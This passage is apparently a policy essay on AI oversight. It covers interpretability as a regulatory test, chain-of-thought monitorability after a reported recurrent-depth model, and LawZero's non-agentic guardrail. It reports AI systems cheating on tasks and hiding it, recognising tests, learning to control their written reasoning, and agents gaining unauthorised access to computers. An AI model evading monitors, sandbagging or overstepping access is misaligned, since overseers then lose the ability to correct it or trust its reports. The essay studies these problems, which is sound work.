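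Under a purchasing rule that rewarded readable neurons, a government would have paid for that change whether or not the model as a whole had become easier to understand. Cammarata warns against optimising a single "cleanliness" score for much the same reason. Such a score would also become outdated quickly. A government that chose a measure in 2023 would probably have given up on neurons and written sparse autoencoders into the rules. The recent results come mostly from open models, and testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a sympathetic reply to Goodfire, that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

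### Does safe use depend on seeing inside?

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that governments shouldn't make interpretability the test. They think seeing inside a system is unnecessary when people can check its outputs independently, and insufficient when nobody monitors how it is used or can withdraw it. Their main comparison is with surgeons. A hospital relies on exams, supervised practice, records of results, malpractice suits and the power to take away a licence, and doesn't need a theory of how a surgeon's brain works.

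They also cite a clinical study in which researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it. They conclude that understanding a fault doesn't mean anyone can correct it. They would instead authorise each use of an AI system separately, and only if it met all six of these conditions: a defined purpose, independent checks, monitoring after release, a responsible organisation, a way for people to appeal and a procedure for withdrawal. By this standard, American credit law does well on reasons and appeals but badly on monitoring. Monitoring is also weak in medicine, where only 62 of 692 approved AI devices had a study planned to track their performance after release.

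This is persuasive for a credit model or a medical scanner, because each does one job and the lender or hospital eventually finds out whether the loan defaulted or the patient was ill. Rudin's argument still holds if a simple, readable model does the job equally well, because its mistakes are easier to find. But a well-monitored opaque model could easily be safer than a readable one that nobody checks.

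The argument is weaker for general-purpose agents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers who don't understand a model's internal mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and so struggle to rule it out. Outside tests are least reliable in the same cases. Konrad and colleagues themselves report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could often tell a test from real use. Given one transcript of each, it would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A surgeon who behaved well only during exams would soon build up a bad record, but an AI system that behaved well only during tests might do great damage the first time it misbehaved.

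Konrad and colleagues accept that inspection is probably the most direct way to detect a hidden objective, but argue that detection doesn't give control, again pointing to the 53-point gap. This objection matters more to a developer who hopes to repair the model than to a regulator deciding whether to approve it. Finding a hidden objective would be reason enough to refuse approval, even if no engineer knew how to remove it. A clean result is harder to act on, because today's tools can find some dangerous tendencies but can't show that a model has none. A government could reasonably require developers to give inspectors access and report what they find, but it would have little basis yet for treating a good interpretability score as proof of safety.

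## Rules to keep AI reasoning readable

Overseers can already read the chain of thought that many AI models write before they answer, though nobody can yet trace a leading model's decisions neuron by neuron. How long the chain of thought stays readable depends on how developers design and train their models. In September 2026, a news report that OpenAI had changed the architecture of its leading model made it a practical question whether governments could forbid a design because it makes AI harder to oversee.

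### Why models write out their reasoning

A transformer sends text through a fixed stack of layers, each of which builds on the results of the layers below it. At the top it produces one token, adds it to the text and starts again at the bottom. The number of layers, which researchers call the model's depth, limits how many steps it can take in sequence before producing a token. If a problem needs more steps, the model must write down an intermediate result and read it back.

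In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as written text, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). While the model works on one token, it can draw on its internal results from earlier tokens, but each layer can use only results from lower layers.

Recurrent depth loosens this limit by repeating the same layers several times before the model writes the next token.

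```
Standard transformer
text so far → all layers → next token, added to the text → all layers → next token → ...

Recurrent depth
text so far → all layers → same layers again → same layers again → next token → ...
              (internal numbers that people cannot read)
```

Suppose a model has 100 layers and a problem takes 10,000 sequential steps. A standard model must write about 100 tokens to solve it. A model that runs its layers twice for each token needs about 50, and one that runs them 100 times could go straight to the answer. Real models write far more than the minimum, so a little of this recurrence might not change anything an overseer would notice, but a lot of it could make written reasoning unnecessary.

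Companies use automated monitors, usually other AI models, to read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can work far better than watching only its actions and answers. Researchers use the broader term monitorability, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as the degree to which overseers can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended.

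Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why the written reasoning may be informative, the first much stronger than the second. On a hard problem, the model needs to write out its reasoning, so the text must contain information that the model uses. On an easier problem, the model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, in which case harmless-looking text is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The value of the text as evidence therefore depends heavily on how hard a problem has to be before the model needs to write.

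### A shared warning, then Astra

In July 2025, Korbak published a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere. They described readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity that new architectures or changes in training could destroy. For example, if a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the reasoning may become a poorer guide to how the model reached its answer.

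They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks) and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They did not ask for a law. A developer considering an architecture without readable reasoning might think about whether to proceed, and explain its decision in the system card if it released the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed similar norms in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026). Its example was a company that rejects a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

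The first big test of these norms came on 1 September 2026, when the news site The Information reported, based on an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the reaction. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, thought the change, if confirmed, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He and others feared a move towards "neuralese", reasoning that stays inside the model in a form people cannot read.

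Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little reasoning without writing it down, so on this measure Astra would still have to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to his post. Greenblatt and Pachocki both co-authored the 2025 paper.

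Pachocki's figure is a good answer to the fear that Astra no longer needed written reasoning. In the earlier example, a model with twice the depth still has to write about 50 tokens. But outsiders could not check the figure or even be sure of the design. A week later, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still treated the architecture as a rumour and questioned whether this kind of looping hides reasoning at all.

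OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In the system card, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, OpenAI acknowledged a "decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability" and said it took this very seriously. It also argued that the main protection against a misbehaving model is the model's underlying alignment, with monitoring as an additional layer. That order of priority is sensible, since a model that never misbehaves needs no monitor, but it is only partly reassuring because OpenAI also said that reading chains of thought had been an important part of how it understood misalignment.

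In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had also warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

### How much has changed?

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examines what makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. It covers pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data written by models. Monitorability is hard to measure directly, so the researchers tracked two proxies: how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains.

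| Part of development | What OpenAI found | Would a ban on recurrent depth prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining | Models reason better without writing | No |
| Some changes to architecture | Models reason better without writing | Only where the change is recurrent depth |
| Reinforcement learning | Can give models more control over their written reasoning | No |
| Data written by models | Can give models more control over their written reasoning | No |

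OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. For instance, a model may write out its reasoning even when it could solve the problem without doing so. But the company concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. This conclusion is more believable because it is unwelcome to OpenAI, which relies on such monitoring.

The finding about pretraining matters most for a regulator. Developers judge pretraining partly by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can consistently do more without writing out their reasoning. Model size could explain some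 of that correlation, since bigger models usually have more layers as well as lower perplexity. Still, developers are unlikely to stop lowering perplexity, because that is the basic aim of pretraining.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view from outside the companies. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. The institute then tracked the properties that monitoring relies on while testing new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

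A Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026; the title asks whether AI has learned mental arithmetic), describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. The researchers rated each problem by how long a student who does well in competitions would need to solve it. Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed problems rated at about 6 minutes.

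That is nearly a sevenfold increase. Another increase of the same proportion would bring the figure to about four and a half hours, although one increase does not establish a trend. Pachocki's number gave the impression of a smaller change, but both figures can be right because depth and student time measure different things. A company can therefore truthfully report a modest change in depth while the property that overseers care about changes a lot.

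The 40-minute figure applies to competition mathematics, and a model might need to write out its reasoning much sooner when it plans a long series of actions on a computer. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It saw no sign that the decline would reverse on its own.

Findings on the other measure went out of date within months. In March 2026 OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and found that none could reliably control its written reasoning, with scores from 0.1% to 15.4%. The company called this good news. By December the UK institute found that recent models were better at it, though they still struggled to keep it up over very long reasoning. It tested models only with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often this happens in ordinary use. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*,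 points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores very highly, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist.

### Disclosure, review or prohibition

Disclosure is the mildest requirement a government could impose. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give outsiders access to chains of thought and report four indicators: whether the text reads naturally, whether it is faithful to what drives the answer, how often a monitor detects misbehaviour, and how much the monitor gains from seeing the reasoning. For example, if a monitor catches 60% of misbehaviour from actions alone and 85% when it can also read the reasoning, the gain is 25 percentage points. If that gain fell to 5 points in the next model, the reasoning would have lost most of its value for monitoring, even if it still read naturally.

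An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them reports all four indicators, but that each indicator has been reported by at least one of them, which is a good argument that the demand is practical. Part of this reporting is already in place in Europe. Constantin reports that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers file the monitorability reports requested in 2025 with the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. In the 1970s the EPA had to subpoena test data before it could judge what carmakers were able to do. A standing duty to report would spare an AI regulator some of that work.

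Korbak and colleagues considered asking companies to show users a model's full reasoning, but took no position on it. Disclosure would put companies under pressure to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits by training the reasoning to look harmless, which could make it less informative. Requiring companies to give access to a regulator or an independent tester instead carries less of that risk.

Disclosure also leaves the decision with the company. OpenAI told the public that Astra was harder to monitor and released it anyway.

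A government could go further and set a threshold for outside review. It could, for instance, require a review when the longest problems a new model can solve without writing out its reasoning take people more than twice as long as the longest its predecessor could solve that way. The factor of two is only an illustration, but Astra would have easily exceeded it. The reviewers could ask what the company had gained from the change, whether other safeguards made up for the loss of readable reasoning, and whether an earlier version of the model would do nearly as well.

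*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, describes who might do this work. The chief executives of frontier AI companies have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. GovAI wants these evaluators to examine, among other things, how companies monitor their own AI agents, and to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Evaluators with this access could look at an unreleased model's design instead of relying on a post by the company's chief scientist.

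The main advantage of a threshold is that setting it wrong does little harm. If it is too low, some companies go through an unnecessary review, and if it is too high, officials can lower it for the next generation of models. Its weakness is that models may recognize the test. Volkswagen had to write software for its cars to detect laboratory tests, but AI models often raise the possibility that they are being tested without anyone designing them to. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网. A regulator would need to treat a good score with some suspicion and repeat the measurement on reasoning from real use.

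The strictest choice is a ban. In *Suspicious Minds*, the lawyers Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. That principle could support a ban. They begin with an attack in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of OpenAI itself. Hashim notes that many people think OpenAI could have stopped the attack much sooner if it had monitored the agents' reasoning better. As a legal rule, the principle would cover much more than recurrent depth, including ordinary improvements in pretraining that let models do more without writing out their reasoning.

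Competition is the best reason to prefer a binding rule to a norm. Recurrent depth can get more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model. The company that uses it gets that benefit, but the loss of oversight endangers everybody. A company that would rather keep its models readable may therefore feel forced to follow its rivals, and a rule that bound all of them would remove that pressure. Pachocki's call for coordination suggests that at least some people inside the companies see it this way. By Arthur's reasoning, this is also a good time for a ban, because it would be less disruptive before companies have built several generations of models and tools around the technique.

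AISI, the government body with perhaps the best measurements, "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It plans to work with companies on good practice that could later inform formal standards. The institute tests models before release in partnership with the companies, so it has a practical reason to stay on good terms with them. It may also be cautious because its own results have changed quickly.

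### Could a ban on recurrent depth work?

A law would first have to define what it forbids. The obvious definition is any model that runs the same layers more than once per token. Inspectors with access to the code could check this easily, and the EU's AI Act already requires developers to document their models' architecture. But developers could get the same amount of sequential computation without loops by building models with more layers. A 200-layer model that runs its layers once takes as many steps in sequence before writing each token as a 100-layer model that runs them twice, though it needs more memory and costs more to build.

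A law could instead limit total depth, say to twice that of GPT-4. This would cover both models, but better pretraining would still let developers get more unwritten reasoning out of the same number of steps. The limit would also be meaningless for a successor to the transformer that did not have layers in the same sense.

The remaining option is to limit the result rather than the design, for example by prohibiting the release of any model that can solve problems above a certain difficulty without writing out its reasoning. This is much more like the emission limits of 1970, but it could also be far stricter than a ban on recurrent depth. If lower perplexity always brings more unwritten reasoning, a fixed limit would eventually stop developers from improving pretraining. Some people would welcome that, but a government should not cause it as an unintended effect of regulating recurrent depth.

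Training can make reasoning less readable just as architecture can, and none of these laws would regulate it. In a small experiment for the safety card of its Gemini 4 Argon model, which Cheng quotes, Google found that rewarding a model directly for its reasoning text made the text less informative about misbehaviour. OpenAI's policy is not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it found that it had accidentally done so with some models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely accepts OpenAI's evidence that the harm was small, and says this evidence removed about 80% of the reviewer's added concern about those models. An outside inspector would probably miss accidental grading too, since OpenAI could miss it in its own training runs.

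The case for a ban also assumes that the written reasoning is worth protecting. That reasoning is incomplete, because models sometimes leave out things that influenced an answer, or justify a decision after they have made it. Rudin makes a similar complaint about simple models meant to explain complicated ones. But unlike those simple models, a chain of thought can be part of the computation it describes. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* (Dhoot) reports an example from an experiment on eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but when using a hint took real calculation, they had to write that calculation out.

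*Monitoring Monitorability* argues that overseers need only enough information to predict the behaviour that worries them, such as harmful actions, rather than a faithful record of everything inside a model. This is right, but it makes a permanent ban harder to justify. A model's written reasoning is most reliable when the model cannot do the task without it, and the range of such tasks is shrinking even without recurrent depth. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms always require difficult reasoning, though they expect that many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection.

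Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much a ban would reduce capability. According to Raschka, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. But OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra uses recurrent depth or published how the model would perform without it. To estimate the reduction, a regulator would need two versions of the same model, one with loops and one without, and only a large developer could afford to train them. The British government similarly had to ask the Atomic Energy Authority about the authority's own reactor.

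Rules to keep reasoning readable could also make AI less safe in some ways. Some researchers think developers could make models behave better by directly rewarding good reasoning, even though this might make the reasoning less useful to monitors. Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm commitment to protect chains of thought in their present form could rule out such methods. The Frontier Model Forum treats readability as one consideration among many, which other safety benefits could outweigh. draganover reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already discussing how to move beyond this kind of monitoring. A law requiring such monitoring might remain in force after it stopped being useful, as the Pentagon's Ada requirement did outside weapons software.

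### Can training restore what is lost?

A ban would be less necessary if developers could repair the damage afterwards. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to do this by rewarding a model for reasoning that helps predict its answer. The model writes several chains of thought for the same question. The training procedure then compares an answer's probability after its own chain with that answer's average probability across all the chains.

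Suppose an answer has a probability of 80% after its own chain of thought, and 10%, 5% and 5% after three others. The average is 25%, so the ratio of the first probability to the average is 3.2. The reward is the logarithm of this ratio, adjusted for the length of the answer, and here it is positive. If the answer is equally likely after every chain, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero, because a reader who saw the chain would learn nothing about what the model would do. The method also penalises the model for changing which answers follow from a given text, because it could otherwise raise its reward by giving words private meanings.

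In one experiment, the researchers first trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly. Shorter reasoning makes a model cheaper to run but leaves out steps that a monitor might need. On a set of science questions, the reasoning's score for completeness and clarity fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

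Another experiment used a smaller model that had learned in earlier training to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. After the repair, the model cheated in 27% of its solutions, down from 86%, and a monitor caught 37% of the cheating, up from 1%. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of all solutions to about 17%, which is a big improvement but still more than any company would want in a model it released.

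The method rewards the total information a chain of thought gives about an output, which can rise without helping a monitor. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) divides that total into information about the property the monitor cares about, such as whether the output is harmful, and everything else. If the total is 3 units, of which 1 concerns harm, training could raise it to 4 by adding a unit about style and leave the information about harm at 1. In the paper's experiments, monitors generally became more accurate as the total rose, but this isn't guaranteed. Anwar and colleagues add that no training objective can ensure that a model doesn't learn to write reasoning that only looks easy to monitor.

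Training had caused the damage in all of these experiments, so it is unclear whether the same repair would work on a model with recurrent depth. Such a model could do more of its work in internal states, and better training might make its text reliably indicate the answer without showing how the model reached it. That could be enough for many monitoring purposes. Somebody could test the repair by training a small model with loops and applying it. A company would have good reason to pay for that experiment if the law set a minimum for how well monitors must perform, because success would let it keep the cheaper design. It would have much less reason to do so if the law banned recurrent depth.

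## Public money for non-agentic AI

A government can fund an alternative to the leading AI design instead of restricting what developers may build, as a ban on recurrent depth would. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to make predictions without having goals of its own.

### How two governments came to back LawZero

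Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with about US$30 million from donors. By the time it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation, it had raised more than US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*.

Government support began with statements of intent. On 14 February 2026, Canadian and German ministers signed a joint declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a "potential area for future cooperation", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Five days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer". Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, reported that LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff but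 could not yet say how much money it was seeking.

On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of "up to" C$300 million from Canada and Germany. That is a ceiling, although BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) described the money as "secured". Germany's half, about €100 million, will support research and development at a new German site, according to an AFP story published by Unternehmen-Heute, *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*. The story doesn't mention any payment so far, or any technical result that LawZero must achieve to receive the money. LawZero plans to expand its research team, open an office in Berlin and set up computing facilities in Canada with the Canadian data centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

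The ministers cited both safety and technological independence. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, called the project an alternative to autonomous AI agents that might prove uncontrollable. Solomon also spoke of building AI "on Canadian terms", and the February declaration was part of a wider effort to depend less on foreign technology. Governments that want independence may keep funding the project even if safety results are slow. However, this goal also ties the money to particular places, which may not be where the research is cheapest.

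LawZero says it is a non-profit so that neither markets nor governments can put pressure on it. If all the public money arrives, two governments will have given it about six times as much as its early donors did. That would make it harder for LawZero to stay independent of those governments.

### How Scientist AI should work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design, in which one part proposes explanations of the data and another uses them to give probabilities for answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls these parts the Explainer and the Predictor.

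The design is based on a theory about how AI systems acquire goals that nobody chose. Today's models first learn to imitate the writing of humans, who have goals such as staying alive. Developers then reward the models for outputs that people like, which can teach the models to influence people. Bengio and colleagues want to remove both sources of these goals.

The first step is to relabel the training data. Measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone communicated it. For example, a web page claiming that the Earth is flat would become a record that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. In the same way, the system could learn that a character in a novel begs not to die without learning to beg for its own survival.

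The Predictor then learns to estimate how likely any statement is, given the data. Its target is the Bayesian posterior. To calculate this, one would start with every possible explanation of the world, giving simpler ones more weight, and then shift weight towards those that fit the data better. Nobody can do the full calculation, so the Predictor is a neural network trained to approximate the result.

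The Explainer suggests statements relevant to a question. Whenever the data record that someone made a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true. The Predictor should learn from this how to judge claims that nobody has measured directly.

Outside science, though, most training data consist of claims, so the Predictor might learn to treat "true" as "widely repeated". Bengio and colleagues expect it to avoid this because a single fact often explains many separate claims more simply than the claims could explain each other, but they accept that developers would have to test this assumption. It seems likely to hold for the boiling point of water, but less so for a popular myth.

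### Blocking an agent's action

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable essay from November 2026, says Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini. The guardrail would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that chance is too high.

*AI Safety* (2026) uses the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the computers belong to a hospital, and the harm to avoid is losing access to patients' records. The Explainer generates the hypothesis that the patch is incompatible with the records database, and the Predictor assigns this a 3% probability. The Predictor also estimates a 60% chance of losing access to the records if the patch is incompatible and a 0.2% chance if it is not.

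```
chance of an outage = (3% × 60%) + (97% × 0.2%) = about 2%
```

With a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the patch. The hospital's engineers can also use the explanation to see what to check. If they test the patch and find it compatible, the estimate drops to 0.2% and the guardrail lets the agent proceed. A real system would average over several sets of explanations.

A fixed limit on risk works badly in an emergency. If attackers are already inside the network, the chance of an outage might be 30% without a patch and 5% with it. A 1% limit would block the patch even though it makes an outage less likely. Bengio and colleagues therefore have the guardrail compare the risk of acting with the risk of not acting, using log-odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

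```
increase in risk = log(odds of harm if the agent acts) − log(odds of harm if it does not)
```

If the chance of an outage without the patch is 0.1%, installing the untested patch raises the log-odds of an outage by about 3.0, making the odds roughly 20 times higher. Installing the tested patch raises the log-odds by about 0.7, which roughly doubles the odds. A limit of 1.6, which allows the odds to rise about fivefold, would block the untested patch and allow the tested one. In the emergency, installing the patch lowers the log-odds, so the guardrail would allow it.

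Somebody still has to write down what counts as harm, a choice that Bengio and colleagues leave to people and call very difficult. If the hospital lists only outages, the guardrail will not check whether a patch leaks patients' records. The Predictor can evaluate several readings of a vague description and use the most cautious, but it cannot add a harm that nobody thought of.

### What the safety case requires

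LawZero published its formal safety case for the Predictor in July 2026 and announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The central requirement is that training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

If a well-known AI system forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. Developers who kept whichever version of the system made published forecasts that most often came true might unintentionally choose the one that was best at frightening depositors, and its accuracy record would look excellent.

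LawZero's design trains the Predictor on a fixed set of data and doesn't use what happens after the Predictor publishes a forecast. Those events can enter the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations. The design also bars developers from using a Predictor's effects on the world to choose its successors. A company would find that restriction hard to obey, since most companies improve a product by watching how customers respond.

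Some forecasts affect the world even if training is neutral. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is low and a 90% chance if it is high. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate, so choosing between them determines how likely the bank is to fail. Bengio and colleagues give that choice to separate code that people can read and audit, and this code can pick the safer forecast.

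The main theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

```
chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R
```

All possible Predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training favours any. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. If training makes them a billion times more common, the limit is 100% and the theorem is no reassurance.

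Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small. They consider only harms that the guardrail could not allow through a single ordinary mistake. For such a harm to occur, the guardrail would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. If a disaster required ten false reassurances, each with an independent 1% chance, all ten would occur about once in 100 billion billion attempts. Training also doesn't reward effects on the world, so it doesn't directly favor Predictors that make these mistakes.

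### Could a predictor acquire goals anyway?

The weak point is the assumption that the ten false reassurances would be independent. If a Predictor had acquired a hidden goal, that one cause could produce all ten, and multiplying their separate probabilities would be meaningless. The risk would then depend on how common hidden goals are among Predictors accurate enough to be useful. The theorem doesn't establish how common they are, but shows what would follow if dangerous Predictors were rare and training did not make them much more common.

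Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would have to affect the Explainer's statements, where auditors might see it, or else make the Predictor give wrong probabilities on safety questions. The Predictor would have to keep those wrong probabilities consistent with everything else it predicts, and training penalises wrong answers.

The strength of that penalty depends on the questions used in training. If only one question in a million were about serious danger, a Predictor could underestimate the danger every time and its average error would barely change. A developer would need to train it heavily on dangerous situations, which are the hardest to collect data about because most have never happened.

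A Predictor might also contain knowledge that never appears in its written explanations. AI researchers call extracting this knowledge the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved it. They argue that the safety case doesn't need a full solution, because a Predictor that used hidden knowledge to cause harm would still have to make a coordinated series of errors.

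Overall, the safety case gives a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals than in a system trained by trial and error to get results. It gives no basis yet for putting a number on the risk. It also leaves out several other risks:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- people who deliberately misuse the system
- inputs designed to fool it
- groups of Predictors that affect one another

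Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from a system's answers whether its training ignored consequences. Regulators would therefore have to inspect the training itself, including how the developer chose between versions, which is much more intrusive than running a car through a test cycle.

There is also little to inspect so far. The safety case states what relabelling the data must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. It proposes experiments, such as asking the same question in different wordings and languages to see whether the probabilities agree. The accuracy argument also depends on the Predictor gradually approaching the ideal answers, which nobody can confirm without building it. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

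### Why tools become agents

People were arguing about non-agentic AI long before LawZero existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and shows it to the user, who decides whether to take it. He thought researchers worried about dangerous agents had neglected this possibility.

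Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would lose to agents. Having a person approve every step is slow and expensive, so a company that lets its system act on its own would outcompete one that doesn't. Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own experiments and data will learn more than one that takes whatever data it gets.

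LawZero can't easily escape the economic argument, because turning a good predictor into an agent takes very little work. For example, a company that wants to cut its electricity bill could ask the Predictor about three plans.

| Plan | Chance of cutting the bill by a tenth | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate a new contract | 30% | 0.1% |
| Move heavy computing to the night | 60% | 0.2% |
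| Switch off the backup cooling | 70% | 8% |

A short program could query the Predictor for these numbers, pick the plan most likely to succeed and carry it out. Together, the program and the Predictor would be an agent, which in this case would switch off the cooling. With a guardrail set at 1%, the agent would move the computing to the night instead. The Predictor would give the same answers in both cases.

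Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could build agents on top of the Predictor and that their guarantees don't cover those agents. They aim to put any goals in code that people can read, so that an auditor could find the line containing "cut the bill" and check whether the guardrail is switched on. That would be a real improvement on a goal hidden in billions of weights. But a law that only required companies to use non-agentic models would achieve little, because a company could comply and still run the short program without a guardrail.

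Gwern's argument about learning applies to Scientist AI, whose training rules out the trial and error that teaches leading models to finish long tasks. Bengio and colleagues argue that Scientist AI can keep all the knowledge that today's models get from predicting text, because the relabelled data contain everything in the original data. That may be right, but finishing a programming project takes more than knowing what a skilled programmer would type next. Scientist AI is likely to compete better at forecasting and checking scientific hypotheses than at office work.

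### Agents with a guardrail are still agents

As a guardrail, Scientist AI wouldn't have to outperform agents at their tasks. *AI Safety* treats it as one part of a larger system in which independent checks and operational controls also limit what agents can do. But this role doesn't fit well with Wildberger's reason for funding it, because he wanted an alternative to autonomous agents and a guardrail is useful only to people who run them.

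A guardrail resembles the catalytic converter, which carmakers could adopt quickly because it did not displace the petrol engine. An AI company could likewise add a guardrail while keeping its models, its staff's skills and its customers. But carmakers fitted converters because the law limited emissions. A grant to LawZero funds a guardrail that AI companies could install, but does not require them to do so.

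Companies might hesitate to use a guardrail because of false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail that catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of the harmless ones would stop 99 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked actions would be harmless. A hospital might accept this, but many businesses would raise the threshold for blocking until the interruptions stopped, which would let some harmful actions through.

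The guardrail also has to understand the agent's work well enough to predict its consequences. Checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, so a weaker system can sometimes supervise a stronger one. The weaker system is much less likely to succeed if the stronger one writes code with a flaw that only another expert would notice. LawZero would have to keep improving its Predictor as agents improve, and a one-off grant doesn't pay for that indefinitely.

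A good guardrail could increase the use of agents by making companies willing to trust them with riskier jobs. Overall risk would still fall if the guardrail removed more risk than the additional and riskier jobs added. But the wider use of agents would move AI development further from the future that Wildberger described, and the profits would continue to fund better agents.

### What C$300 million can buy

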